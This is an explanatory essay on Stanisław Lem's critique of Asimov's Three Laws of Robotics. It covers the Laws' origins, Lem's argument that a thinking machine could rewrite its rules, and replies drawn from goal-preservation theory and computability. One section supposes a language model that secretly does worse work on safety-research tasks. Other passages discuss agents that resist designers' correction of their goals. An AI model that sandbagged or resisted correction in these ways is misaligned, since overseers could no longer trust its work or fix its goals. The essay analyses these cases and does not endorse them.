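# Stanisław Lem's Critique of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics

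## What are the Three Laws, and where did Lem criticise them?

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) invented for the robots in his science fiction. In his stories, engineers build the rules into each robot's artificial "positronic" brain, and the robot cannot knowingly break them. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) did not believe that anyone could build such rules into a machine that really thought. He argued this in an essay, *Robots in Science Fiction*, published in German in 1969 and in English in 1970, and in *Fantastyka i futurologia* ("Science Fiction and Futurology"), a two-volume study of the genre from 1970.

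In brief, the Laws are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov worked out the Three Laws with John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, in a conversation in December 1940, and each later credited the other. The First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!", and all three first appeared together in "Runaround" (1942).

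The "unless" clauses rank the Laws. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as a thought experiment in engineering design and spelled out what the ranking implies. The Second Law makes robots servants, but the First overrides it, so nobody can use a robot as an accomplice in a murder or a suicide. The Third Law requires a robot to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two, so a robot ordered to dismantle itself must comply unless its loss would harm someone. The First Law still requires the robot to use judgment. In "Robbie", Asimov's first robot story, the robot snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. The First Law has no clause about small injuries that prevent large ones, so Robbie has to weigh one against the other.

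### A robot that runs in circles

In the story "Runaround", the Laws go wrong without anyone breaking them. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are stranded at a station on Mercury and need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan casually orders a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool, without indicating that their lives depend on it. Because Speedy is expensive, its makers have strengthened its Third Law so that it will take better care of itself.

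Near the pool there is a gas that can destroy the robot. Asimov's Laws work more like forces of varying strength than a list of priorities. If they were a strict list, Speedy would go in and perhaps perish, because an order outranks self-protection. Instead, the force of the order stays the same wherever Speedy stands, while the force of self-protection grows as the robot nears the danger. Because the order was weak and the Third Law unusually strong, the two balance at a certain distance from the pool. Speedy retreats when it gets closer than that and advances when it gets farther away. As The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* describes, the robot keeps circling the pool, neither obeying nor giving up.

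The engineers first use chemicals to increase the danger and drive Speedy back towards them, but this only moves the point of balance, and the robot settles into a new path. Powell then walks out into the deadly sunlight, too far to get back by himself. His danger triggers the First Law, which is far stronger than the other two, and Speedy breaks off to rescue him.

Speedy has not malfunctioned, and each rule works as its designers intended. The problem arises because the designers and Donovan set the rules' strengths without thinking of this case.

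### What Asimov wanted from the Laws

Asimov's first purpose was literary and slightly polemical. As a young reader in the 1930s, he had tired of stories in which a robot destroys its maker. He traced this plot to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and to *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot". He later named the fear behind it the Frankenstein complex. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), part of which a University of Michigan page reprints, he wrote that he "resented the purely faustian interpretation of science". He granted that knowledge has its dangers but saw no reason to respond by retreating from knowledge. He wanted his own robots to be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers", a phrase Clarke quotes.

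The Laws may not have taken Asimov far from the old plot of robots rebelling against their makers. In *Quixote's Mills*, a psychological study of how people in fiction meet machines, Plank (1973) pointed out that rules against rebellion make sense only where someone expects one. He cited the sixth chapter of *I, Robot*, Asimov's 1950 collection, in which the robot psychologist Susan Calvin warns that robots would resent their human masters if the First Law did not hold them back. On this reading, the Frankenstein complex is still present in the stories, because the engineers share it and have designed their robots to prevent the rebellion they fear.

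Asimov also came to defend the Laws as common sense about tools. A tool should be safe to use, which is why a hammer has a handle and why some electrical devices cut the current when it may be passing through the user. It should do its job as far as it safely can. And it should last, unless the job or somebody's safety requires its destruction. Asimov held that he had only put into words what every toolmaker already knew. When people asked whether engineers would ever use the Laws in real robots, he said yes, and that the Laws were the only way in which rational people could deal with robots, "or with anything else". An engineering objection like Lem's is therefore relevant, which it would not be if Asimov had offered the Laws only as a device for telling stories.

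The Three Laws were still a very good device for telling stories. Asimov wrote that "there was just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" for new plots, and he was relieved that he could always find a new angle in their 61 words. In one story an engineer tells a robot to pull a bar towards it "firmly". The robot, which is much stronger than a man, bends the bar and ruins the controls of an experimental spaceship. In "Liar!" a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear.

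"Little Lost Robot" is the cleverest of these stories and the closest to a real design problem. Its robots work beside people exposed to low doses of radiation, which are safe for humans for a short time but ruin positronic brains. The robots keep destroying themselves in needless rescues, so their makers remove the second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. This stops the rescues, but a robot could now drop a heavy weight above someone's head, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Dropping the weight is harmless while the robot can still catch it, and the shortened law doesn't require the robot to do so.

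The legal scholars De Cooman and Petit (2023), in *Asimov for Lawmakers*, take stories like these as a warning to legislators who cite the Laws as a model, since the stories "describe failures of the Three Laws, not successes". They are right, but in most of these failures the robot applies its rules faithfully, and either the wording or the situation makes the result absurd. The robot hardly ever sets the rules aside. Asimov was not quite consistent about why. In the early stories the Laws are a carefully engineered safety feature that a manufacturer can adjust. Later they are part of the mathematics of the positronic brain, and a roboticist in *The Caves of Steel* (1954) thinks it would take a century to work out the theory of such a brain afresh. In both versions the Laws are built in, and the robot cannot change them.

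Asimov came nearest to giving up this premise in *Robots and Empire* (1985), fifteen years after Lem's book. In the novel, two robots reason their way to a "Zeroth Law" that nobody programmed into them, which puts humanity as a whole above any single person. One robot acts on it, and the strain of not knowing whether it has chosen rightly destroys its brain.

Lem disputed the premise that designers could permanently fix such rules in a mind able to think for itself. Asimov's many stories about misread rules therefore do not answer this objection, though they show that he was not naive about rules.

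### Lem's book and Lem's essay

Lem had trained in medicine and is best known for the novel *Solaris* (1961). He had also written at length about cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, in *Dialogi* (1957) and *Summa Technologiae* (1964). He read other people's science fiction to learn something from it. In *Chaos jako dialektyka*, the American critic N. Katherine Hayles (1992) writes that he usually summarises the plot, picks out its main ideas, shows that they contradict one another or the known facts, and concludes that the work is idle talk. Her example comes from the essay on robots. She adds that Lem was just as hard on his own early books, and disowned some of them because he came to think their ideas were mistaken.

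Lem accepted that fiction can depart from textbook science. In 1973 he wrote that distorting the world is often a writer's proper means of expression, while in science a distortion can only be an error. But he did not think all distortions were equally worthwhile, and the Laws were an obvious one to test because Asimov recommended them for actual robots.

In *Fantastyka i futurologia*, Lem applies this standard to the whole genre. He set out to build a theory of science fiction, explain his own work, and survey what everyone else had written, and he discusses more than 400 authors. The first part deals with theory, from the language of a literary work to the sociology of the genre and its readers. The second covers the genre's major themes, including catastrophe, outer space, sex, the superman and utopia, and has a chapter titled "Robots and People". Lem judges American writers harshly. *Zwierciadło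 człowieczeństwa*, a 2023 Polish article on visions of artificial intelligence, calls his high regard for Philip K. Dick a remarkable exception. Lem softened his judgement of Dick only for the second edition, in 1972, when he admitted that he had first based it on a few of the weaker books. He said that *Fantastyka i futurologia* expressed his longing for better science fiction than he had found.

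Few English-speaking readers can check this for themselves, because the book has no complete English translation. Russian readers have a two-volume translation, most recently published as Lem (2024), *Фантастика и футурология*. Lem's criticism reached English mainly as separate essays, some taken from the book. The journal *Science Fiction Studies* printed many of these from 1973 on, and a selection later appeared as *Microworlds*.

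This is why so much of the argument has reached readers abroad through the essay on robots, a much slighter piece. Lem wrote it in German for number 21 of *Quarber Merkur*, dated November 1969, according to his footnote to *Remarks Occasioned by Dr. Plank's Essay "Quixote's Mills"* (1973). The Austrian critic Franz Rottensteiner edited this fanzine, an amateur magazine by and for enthusiasts, and also translated the essay into English, according to Hayles. SF Encyclopedia's entry on *SF Commentary* credits him and Werner Koopmann jointly with translating the essays by Lem that appeared in that magazine between 1969 and 1974.

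The English text appeared three times in 1970 and 1971. The Australian fan John Foyster printed it in 1970, in the third number of his small fanzine *Journal of Omphalistic Epistemology*. Bruce Gillespie then reprinted the whole run of Foyster's fanzines in number 19 of his own *SF Commentary*, which Author Wars' entry for *Journal of Omphalistic Epistemology, #3* dates to January–March 1971. Its circulation was also small, at about 240 copies according to Author Wars' *SF Commentary, #19*. Later in 1971 Thomas Clareson included the essay on pages 307 to 325 of *SF: The Other Side of Realism*, an anthology of criticism from a university press. Scholars usually cite that printing.

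The essay, a few pages for German-speaking fans, and the book, a treatise for the Polish public, are so close in date and subject that they are easy to confuse. Plank quotes at length a passage that certainly comes from the essay, in which Lem attributes the sinister robot of older fiction to a religious taboo on making artificial people, but it does not concern the Laws. Lem attacked the Laws in both texts, so a reader who finds a remark of his about Asimov needs to check which one it comes from.

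Lem did not make large claims for the shorter text. Plank had objected that the religious taboo could not account for all the unease that machines arouse. For instance, the spinning machines that frightened the poet Heinrich Heine in England had broken no taboo. Lem replied in the same issue of *Science Fiction Studies* that he had never meant to list every cause, and that the essay, which had appeared in a fanzine, was "a minor thing, written for a limited audience". This concession concerned only the origin of people's fear of robots. His reply does not mention the Three Laws, and he retracted nothing he had written about them.

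## Why did Lem think an intelligent machine could not be bound by the Laws?

Long before Lem wrote, other writers had borrowed the idea of built-in obedience. Clarke notes that two years after the Laws appeared, Lester del Rey was writing of "the mandatory form that would force built-in unquestioning obedience from the robot". Lem had his own reason to object. In the preface to *Fantastyka i futurologia*, he says he is searching science fiction for traces of what may one day happen. Read as a forecast, the Laws imply that engineers can build a mind and permanently fix in advance what it will never do.

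Lem denied this. The last line below paraphrases his position, and the others reconstruct the minimum assumptions needed to reach it.

1. A machine that really thinks can examine its own program and change it, goals included. (Reconstructed.)
2. The Three Laws, once engineers have built them in, are part of that program. (Reconstructed.)
3. So a machine that really thinks can change or drop the Laws. (Follows from lines 1 and 2.)
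4. Rules bind a machine for good only if it cannot change or drop them. (Reconstructed.)
5. So nobody can bind a thinking machine for good with the Laws. (Lem's position.)

On this reconstruction, the obstacle is logical, so better engineering could not remove it. If thinking includes the power to change one's own program, a robot perfectly locked out of its program would not count as intelligent. A robot could therefore stay harmless forever only if it were rather stupid.

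The argument then depends largely on whether intelligence includes the power to rewrite one's goals. If it does by definition, Lem's conclusion is true but somewhat trivial, because Asimov could stop calling his robots "intelligent" and still have them hold conversations, work mines and argue about religion. Human beings also complicate the claim. Nobody can decide to stop feeling hunger, and someone who holds their breath for long enough faints and starts breathing again, which looks very like a built-in constraint in a thinking being. Yet people do go on hunger strike. They cannot remove the drive, but they can act against it for the sake of something else, and the Laws are supposed to govern actions. The human case therefore supports perhaps half of Lem's argument, since it shows that a thinking being can resist a built-in drive but not that it can rewrite one.

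Lem's earlier work makes the premise more plausible than the definition alone does. In *Summa Technologiae* he imagines an engineer who improves a machine through a long series of redesigns, adding deduction, induction and the ability to recognise the same content in different wording. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* reproduces passages in which he calls this a "fluid transition" from a jukebox to a thinking machine. He also doubts that a purely logical device, which sorts everything into true and false, would be the right model, at least early on, and prefers one that works "more or less" well. Such a machine may contain no precise definition of "human" or "injure" for a law to rely on.

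The fluid transition is also a problem for Lem's argument. If a jukebox gradually becomes a thinker, one would expect its built-in constraints to weaken gradually too. That would make the constraints less reliable, but it is far from showing that they could not bind an intelligent machine.

Lem did not think that every machine escapes its rules. Mazur-Lejman (2017), in *Etyka robotów w Bajkach… Stanisława Lema*, cites another of Lem's essays, which describes machines as mere "processors" that run on "algorithms of good behaviour" and lack the personality that governs an intelligence. Mazur-Lejman finds a similar division in Lem's robot fables. Free robots, which can improve themselves, have fled human bondage and founded their own states across the cosmos. The machines they own can do only what their constructors built them to do. One of these can make anything whose name begins with N, and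 when someone orders it to make nothing, it nearly destroys the universe. Mazur-Lejman concludes that machines may endanger their makers because they cannot think for themselves.

Lem's fables are hard to use as evidence that the Laws face a dilemma, in which a stupid machine obeys disastrously and a clever one need not obey at all. In one fable, a machine insists that two and two make seven, then tears itself off its foundations to chase its constructor. Mazur-Lejman treats it as an idiot machine, while Zebrowski (2021), in *Artificial instinct*, sees something very human in its anger at being told it is wrong.

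### A robot that learns what a human is

A law could also stop binding a robot without anyone deleting it. Suppose (the example is not Lem's) that a hospital buys a nursing robot with the First Law built in. The robot has learned from examples to count as human anything that is warm, moves and answers when spoken to. It then meets a patient in a coma, who is warm but neither moves nor answers. The staff correct the robot, and it widens its idea of a human. Later it watches them switch off a ventilator after a patient's brain has died, and it narrows the idea to people who may recover. Nobody told it to use that test, and it may now fail to count a patient in a very long coma as human.

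The meaning of "harm" can shift in the same way. At first the robot treats a needle as harmful because it hurts. Then it learns that injections help patients, and infers that distress doesn't count as harm when there is a long-term benefit. By that reasoning, it stops a man with a weak heart from going home, even though this distresses him.

The First Law in the robot's memory still has its original wording. Engineers could freeze the meanings of the words too, but then the robot would never have learned that the comatose patient was human. They could make it ask permission before adopting a new meaning, which works as long as people understand the change they are approving. The Conversation similarly notes that existing machines become partly unpredictable when they adjust their routines to the people and things around them.

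This objection seems stronger than the one from the nature of intelligence, because it does not require an act of will by the robot. But it also proves less, since a learning robot may not drift from what its makers intended, and some drift is an improvement.

### If the brain cannot work without the Laws

Asimov had an answer to the idea that a robot might drop its Laws. Mazur-Lejman quotes a line from the version of "Robbie" in *I, Robot*, according to which a robot would become completely inoperative long before anything could upset the First Law. The roboticist in *The Caves of Steel* also thinks that building a brain without the Laws would take a century of new theory. On this view, the Laws are part of what makes the brain run rather than a separate item in the robot's program.

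The answer succeeds logically, because a mind could revise most of itself and still stop working if it tampered with the rest. A person who faints while holding their breath is a modest example. Engineers use the same principle in trains that need air pressure to keep the brakes off, so a leak stops the train.

Asimov gives no reason to think that a whole mind could work like this. He stipulates the century of theory, and "Little Lost Robot" counts against it, because in that story the manufacturer removes half of the First Law and the robots keep working. Lem later remarked, in a book of conversations with Tomasz Fiałkowski that Mazur-Lejman also quotes, that according to the general theory of devices and systems a breakdown is always possible. Asimov could accept that as long as every breakdown stops the robot, but that condition is hard to meet. It also doesn't address the case of the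 nursing robot, whose brain is in perfect order and whose First Law is intact.

### Being able to change a goal and wanting to

A thinking machine might also have no reason to rewrite its goals, even if Lem was right that it could. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a rational agent will usually protect its existing goals, because it judges any proposed change by them. He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who alters its goals so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would be content, but it would destroy books, so the original agent has reason to resist the change. In the same way, a robot that truly aimed to keep people safe would refuse to drop the First Law, because it could foresee people getting hurt.

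This is the most damaging reply to Lem's argument, at least in its reconstructed form, because it undermines the assumption that rules bind only those who cannot change them. For example, someone who could train themselves to enjoy cruelty, but never does because the idea appals them, is reliably kind.

The reply has limits. Omohundro himself allowed that an agent might change its goals if storing them took up too much of its resources, if it needed to make a threat believable, or if it had the unusual kind of goal that refers to itself. More importantly for Asimov, the reasoning for preserving goals applies only to what the robot actually wants. If the Laws restrain a mind that wants other things, they are an obstacle to its goals, and the same reasoning gives it grounds to remove them. Plank picked out Susan Calvin's warning in *I, Robot* that robots would turn on people without the First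 Law. The warning suggests that Asimov's robots are at least partly like this.

An agent that protects its goals from change will also resist when its designers try to correct mistakes in those goals. It can protect a goal only if it knows what the goal is. The nursing robot never decided to change what it meant by "human".

A constraint can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Asimov compared the Laws to the safety features of tools, and a safety feature such as a fuse can fail too. Lem concluded only that the Laws could not bind an intelligent machine permanently, so they might still hold on nearly every occasion.

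Even a safeguard that rarely fails can fail often when many robots depend on it. Suppose a million robots each have one occasion a day to break the First Law, and the Law holds 999 times in a thousand. There would still be a thousand failures a day. The failures might not be random, either. Unlike a fuse, a thinking machine might look for ways around its safeguard, and a million robots with the same brain might all find the same one. Hospitals and airlines still rely on safeguards that are known to be fallible, so the Laws could be useful as engineering even if they sometimes failed. But the stories' premise that a robot is unable to break them knowingly would have to be abandoned.

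### Asimov's robots reinterpret their Laws

Asimov came close to the nursing robot's problem in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", published in 1974, four years after Lem's book. In the story, a manufacturer wants robots that people on Earth will accept, and its engineers see that a robot should not give equal weight to the orders of a child, a fool and a criminal. So they build two robots, George Nine and George Ten, and teach them to decide whom to obey by considering a person's mind, character and knowledge and ignoring superficial differences. Later, while in storage, the robots discuss these standards, and each judges the other to be the most suitable human being it knows of. They conclude that they count as human under the Laws and should take priority over ordinary humans.

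Neither robot has tampered with a law. Each has followed its instructions on how to apply one.

The Zeroth Law, which puts humanity above any single person, came about in a similar way. SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* traces the idea to "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which vast immobile machines do very slight harm to individuals for the greater good of humanity. Asimov spelled out the law in *Robots and Empire*, keeping the form of the First Law but replacing "a human being" with "humanity". A robot can often see whether a person is hurt, but it needs a forecast of history to know whether humanity is hurt, and if it trusts the forecast it may injure whoever stands in the way. The robot that acts on the new law does break down under the strain, but only after acting, whereas in "Robbie" the breakdown was supposed to come long before any such act.

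Asimov had imagined machines that stretch the First Law nearly twenty years before Lem's essay. His stories illustrate the modest point that a robot clever enough to apply the Laws to hard cases may be clever enough to reinterpret them. They don't support the strong version of Lem's argument, since these robots don't free themselves by deciding to be free.

### What computability theory adds

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved a limit that applies here, though it differs from Lem's. He showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to write a second program. This second program would take the text of any program and check whether that program stops when run on its own text. It would then run for ever if the answer was yes, and stop if the answer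 was no. Run on its own text, the second program would therefore stop if it runs for ever and run for ever if it stops. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist.

The result also applies to robots. A robot could silently run any given program and hit the nearest person if the program ever stops. There is no general method for telling whether a robot will ever injure someone, because applying it to such robots would solve Turing's problem.

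In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) located the difficulty in the robot's own decision. They adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom a runaway trolley should hit, into a fully predictable situation in which a robot has two options. One option is clearly morally better, but which one depends on a question of the kind Turing studied, so the robot provably cannot work it out by algorithm. They admit that the situation is artificial, but it shows that a robot could have faultless moral rules that it never revises and still be unable to tell what they require.

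Engineers may still be able to build a robot that keeps a given rule. The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but people can verify particular ones. If a program caps the power it sends to a robot's arm, there may be a short proof that it never exceeds the cap. Engineers can refuse to install any program that comes without such a proof, if they accept that this will exclude some harmless programs.

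The same policy could also let the robot rewrite its own program, provided that a fixed checker first confirms a proof that the new version respects the cap. The robot would remain bound as long as it could not tamper with the checker. Lem might answer that a machine with a part it cannot touch is not fully intelligent, which leads back to the dispute over how to define intelligence. Undecidability does not support that answer, because it applies just as much to programs that nobody would call intelligent. The obstacle for the engineers is that "harm" is harder to define precisely than a cap on power.

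### A model that does less than it could

Developers of present-day language models train them, largely by rewarding some outputs over others, until they mostly follow instructions and avoid harm, rather than relying on a law fixed in the machine. To test whether this would secure obedience, suppose a developer gives a trained model two sets of equally hard coding tasks, describing one as safety research and the other as research into making models more capable. The model completes fewer of the safety tasks, although it could do them all, and does not disclose that it is doing worse work.

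Suppose also that the model has been trained to avoid deception, and that the safety tasks involve teaching other models to deceive people, as practice for catching such models. An open refusal might then be defensible. Quietly doing poor work is harder to deal with, because the developer sees only the bad results and may attribute them to a lack of ability.

Such a case would count against the idea that training secures obedience, because the model had its instructions and could have done more. In Asimov's terms, it would look more like a robot putting the First Law's ban on harm ahead of an order than like a rebellion, except that the model kept quiet about it. One model's disobedience would not prove Lem's claim that no intelligent machine could ever be bound. Training instils tendencies, so the case would not show an unbreakable rule failing. The model also would not need to have rewritten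 its own goals, as Lem's thinking machine could, since its scruple came from training.

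## What did Lem think was wrong with robot stories?

Lem's argument that nobody could bind a thinking machine with the Laws was part of a wider complaint about robot stories. He thought writers had taken their robots from religious legend, and that few had seriously asked how such machines would affect the people who lived with them.

### From the homunculus to the robot

In Lem's account, the robot descends from the homunculus, the artificial human of legend and alchemy. The passage Plank quotes from the essay begins with the Christian doctrine that only God creates people. A person who makes another person is therefore trying to become God's equal. The attempt ought to fail, and if it succeeds, the maker must have had satanic help, so the creature is suspect from the start. This is why the golem and other "archetypical robots" of older literature are usually evil, or at least sinister.

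Lem then extends the argument to technology in general, saying that how believers feel about a technology depends on whether their religion has a doctrine about it. Christianity had no doctrine about sewing, so the sewing machine was neutral. It had a little about flight, because angels fly, and for a time theologians regarded attempts to fly as close to blasphemy. It had a great deal about the human mind, so the artificial mind seemed partly the devil's work.

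Lem says that only Mediterranean culture, as Christianity modified it, regards the homunculus as blasphemous. This can be tested, because it implies that artificial people should be less sinister in stories from elsewhere. One of his own examples, the golem, fits poorly because it comes from Jewish legend, and the passage speaks only of Christian dogma. Lem could have answered that Judaism also reserves the creation of people to God, but then the cause would be broader than Christianity.

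Lem argues that Asimov only reversed this pattern, since the homunculus was fated to be wicked and Asimov's engineers have fated the robot to be good. Asimov's account of his motives partly supports the charge, because he started from the old plot in which a robot destroys its maker and changed the ending. In both versions, the devil or the manufacturer settles the creature's character before it has done anything, and neither version allows for a machine that doesn't care about people. But the charge is a little hard on Asimov, because a wicked homunculus needs no further explanation, while his plots depend on working out how a robot with good rules came to do something absurd.

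### Plank's objections and Lem's reply

Plank, a psychologist, found the argument "captivating" but thought that religion could not explain so much. He considered the sewing machine a poor test case. It was also familiar and often ran on muscle power, and either fact might explain why it frightened nobody. The machines that unnerved Heine were just as neutral as the sewing machine. Heine wrote that their rods and wheels moved "almost passionately", and that the English, with their fixed hours for eating steaks and making speeches, had come to seem like machines.

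To explain this, Plank went back to Ernst Jentsch, who proposed in 1906 that an uncanny feeling arises when we doubt whether a thing is alive. The feeling doesn't depend on any doctrine, and a windmill could cause it, which is why Plank opened with Don Quixote charging windmills that he takes for giants. Windmills had stood in La Mancha for thirty years at most when Cervantes wrote, so Quixote was facing a new technology.

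Plank's next objection was that flying had lost its taboo and artificial beings had not. Lem's passage partly answers this. He wrote that belief had dealt "intensively" with the mind, but with flight only through angels. This suggests that the taboo on artificial beings was stronger, and one would expect a stronger taboo to last longer. Also, by 1973 millions of people had flown but nobody had met an artificial person, so people had had no chance to get used to one.

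Lem's theory does not explain why modern fictional robots are still sinister after the belief behind the fear has faded. Plank pointed out that recent robots rebel much as the old ones did. He suspected a universal emotional need, though he left open whether it came from human biology or from history. Lem could have given the duller explanation that writers copy one another. He was making that complaint about science fiction at the time, but he did not use it here.

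Plank's point that the Laws presuppose rebellious robots goes further than Lem's own charge that Asimov only inverted the homunculus. If Plank is right, Asimov kept the rebellious homunculus and used the Laws to restrain it.

In his reply, Lem politely gave way, calling his own account a "selective approximation". He saw no serious disagreement about the blasphemous nature of robots and was more interested in Plank's method. Plank had written in an earlier book that a primitive story teaches the psychologist more than a masterpiece does, because its emotions are not disguised by skill. Lem compared him to a physician, for whom there are no good or bad symptoms, and said that literary criticism could not work that way.

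Lem also doubted that anyone could prove explanations like the critic Sam Lundwall's. Lundwall had suggested that fictional androids have a sex and robots have none because the idea of intimacy with an artificial person both attracts and repels readers. Lem granted that this might be true, but to test it he proposed a statistical analysis of a very large set of works, which would take computers and a lot of money. Plank answered that a decent sample might make the computers unnecessary.

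Lem's doubt also applies to his own theory, which likewise explains a widespread feeling by a hidden cause. The passage supports the theory with little more than the sewing machine, the flying machine and the golem. The cause he proposes is still plausible as one of several.

### The charges against the genre

In the same reply, Lem argued much more angrily against science fiction. He listed the relationship between people and artificial people among the big problems of the future, and said that science fiction writers intentionally showed these problems only out of focus. He compared the writers to the astronomers who once took Mars for an image of the Earth's future and Venus for its past. Those astronomers had run out of observations and filled the gap with their own expectations. Lem did not apply the comparison to robots, but it fits them well, because someone who imagines a machine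 as a villain or a faithful servant is filling a gap in their knowledge with a human character.

Lem also thought science-fiction books had grown too much alike. The French novelist Michel Butor had proposed that science-fiction writers build one imaginary world together, and some of them were indignant. Lem remarked that they had already done 80 or 90 per cent of it. They all used the same faster-than-light travel, time loops, parallel worlds and machines for duplicating people, and a newcomer could hardly follow one book without having read the others. The market was so full that good books had no time to find readers.

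Other genres produce plenty of rubbish too, but Lem thought science fiction had less excuse. In *Philip K. Dick* (1975) he observed that nobody blames Agatha Christie for bad psychology, since anyone who wants the truth about crime can read Dostoevsky. A reader who finds science fiction's picture of the future too crude has no better literature to turn to. Lem wrote elsewhere that the genre had become "a vulgar mythology of technological civilization".

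*レム『SF と未来学』訳者解説*, Yamagata's May 2026 commentary on his Japanese translation of *Fantastyka i futurologia*, summarises the book's chapter on robots in one line. Lem praises *The Future Eve*, an 1886 French novel by Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam in which a fictional Thomas Edison builds an artificial woman for a friend. The novel considers what such a being would mean for society and for the idea of a human being. Lem complains that later science fiction ignores the social effects and plays inconsistent games.

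This complaint is unfair to at least one of Asimov's novels. In *The Caves of Steel*, robots take people's jobs, and a crowd nearly riots because a shop uses robots to serve customers. The complaint fits the early stories better. Most of them take place in laboratories, on space stations or on other planets, with few characters besides two engineers and a faulty robot, so they show little of society.

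Yamagata, who read all 1,200 pages of the German edition, is impatient with the standard behind these judgements. Lem wants science fiction to supply real knowledge about the future, and he admits near the beginning that he writes as someone seeking such knowledge, not as an average reader. He doesn't explain why until chapter 13. He believes that decisions made now will determine the future irreversibly, and he doesn't want to leave the thinking to professional forecasters such as Herman Kahn. Yamagata replies that readers can learn from stories that predict nothing. *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, for example, is a fantasy, but people can still learn from it about damaged ecosystems and how they recover.

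Yamagata also notes that Lem conceded that A. E. van Vogt and Alfred Bester were oddly gripping, although their books failed his test. So Lem knew that the test leaves out much of what makes fiction worth reading. It is a reasonable way to judge a proposal about real machines, but a poor way to judge a whole genre.

### Three machines of Lem's own

Lem's own fiction contains several machines that are neither doomed to be evil nor built to be good. One appears in "The Inquest", a story about Pirx, a modest space pilot who relies more on intuition than on method. *The Uncanny Robots of Pilot Pirx* (Oramus, 2016) recounts how a corporation hires Pirx to command a crew that includes androids and to judge whether they are fit to fly, without telling him which crew members they are. Calder, an android, contrives an accident that will kill the humans and let the androids save the ship, which would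 prove them indispensable in space. The plan needs Pirx to give orders at the critical moment, but he doesn't know what to say and stays silent. Calder has to improvise, does it badly and is destroyed, and the humans fly home.

Obedience does not protect the crew in this story, because Calder has made the commander's orders part of his plan. An android like him might pass any test of obedience. The crew survives because a man fails to act, and no designer would have counted that as a safety feature.

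On the other hand, Calder is an artificial man who plots to kill his human crewmates, which is close to the story Lem said writers should give up. The difference is his motive. According to Oramus, the Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski thinks that Lem's robots fail because of human traits their makers unintentionally gave them, and that Calder combines a perfect intellect with human pride and contempt. The corporation also gave Calder a reason to show off, since the future of his kind depended on the result. These motives explain him better than a curse would, but he is still a very human villain.

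Lem also wrote a story, "The Mask," in which the built-in command is evil. The narrator is a killing machine in the form of a beautiful woman. She gradually discovers her purpose and struggles against her programming to avoid killing the man she was made to destroy. The reader hopes that her programming will fail. Readers of Asimov's stories seldom have reason to hope for this, because the manufacturer gives its robots only decent rules.

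*Golem XIV*, available in English in the collection *Imaginary Magnitude*, is about a computer that the American military builds for war planning. It loses interest in war and lectures humans about themselves. *On Stanislaw Lem’s Imaginary Magnitude* (2025) compares the lecturing computer to "the world's worst Heinlein protagonist". A second machine from the same programme, Honest Annie, does not communicate at all. Golem thinks humans are badly designed. In a lecture that Lem.pl's *Votum separatum* quotes, it argues that organisms exist only to transmit the genetic code, and that "the construction is less perfect than what constructs", meaning that bodies are less perfect than the code that builds them.

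Golem abandons the purpose its builders gave it, as Lem believed a real mind could, but it gives a course of lectures instead of revolting. It is a real alternative to both the homunculus and Asimov's robot because its main interests have little to do with harming or serving anyone. As a model of safety, it offers little comfort, since Golem leaves people alone because it prefers to, and its owners could do nothing if its preferences changed. The story also isn't evidence that great intelligence loses interest in war, because Lem invented Golem's boredom with strategy just as Asimov invented his robots' obedience.

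*Observation on the Spot* (1982) places the constraint in people's surroundings rather than in their minds. The space traveller Ijon Tichy visits the planet Entia, where automated production provides for everyone and people have little left to do. One of its societies has spread tiny devices through its surroundings to form an "ethicsphere", which makes it physically impossible for people to harm one another, even if they hate each other.

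The ethicsphere avoids a large part of Lem's objection to the Laws. An attacker can't escape it by revising his own goals, because the rule is built into the devices around him and not into his mind. Hospitals similarly lock up dangerous drugs rather than rely on everyone's good intentions. But the devices still have to tell a stabbing from an operation, so somebody has to define harm for them, and if applying that definition takes real intelligence, the devices may need constraints of their own. The ethicsphere also constrains its inhabitants just as Asimov's Laws constrain robots, and people who cannot do wrong get no credit for refraining from it.

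### Do the fables break Lem's own rule?

SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* credits him with a critique of "anthropomorphic banalities" in science fiction, but his own *Fables for Robots* (1964) and *The Cyberiad* (1965) seem to conflict with it. Both books are full of robot kings, knights and peasants, with human traits such as greed. A robot dragon pesters a robot damsel, and the robot dogs have robot fleas.

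Lem's defence was that he used the convention for a different purpose. In the fables he uses humanlike robots to make fun of people, not to predict what machines will be like. This fits his view that some of fiction's distortions are worth more than others. SF Encyclopedia places his wit in the tradition of Swift and Voltaire, and no one objects to *Gulliver's Travels* on the ground that a person six inches tall could not have a working brain. Readers can also tell at once that a robot with fleas is not meant as engineering.

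Lem can fairly defend his own robot fables as fantasy rather than forecasts, but the same defence applies to other writers' robot stories. Asimov could have said that the Three Laws were a convention for making puzzles, and for many of the stories that would have been a good answer. He gave up that answer when he recommended the Laws for real machines. Lem's distinction between forecasts and other kinds of fantasy also causes him some trouble. According to Yamagata, he praised Bester's *Tiger! Tiger!* highly but set it aside as fantasy, where one should not look for knowledge about the future. By that rule, nobody should look for such knowledge in Lem's fables either, though some later readers, including Zebrowski, have found a good deal there about artificial minds.

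## Did later critics of rule-based machine ethics take up Lem's argument?

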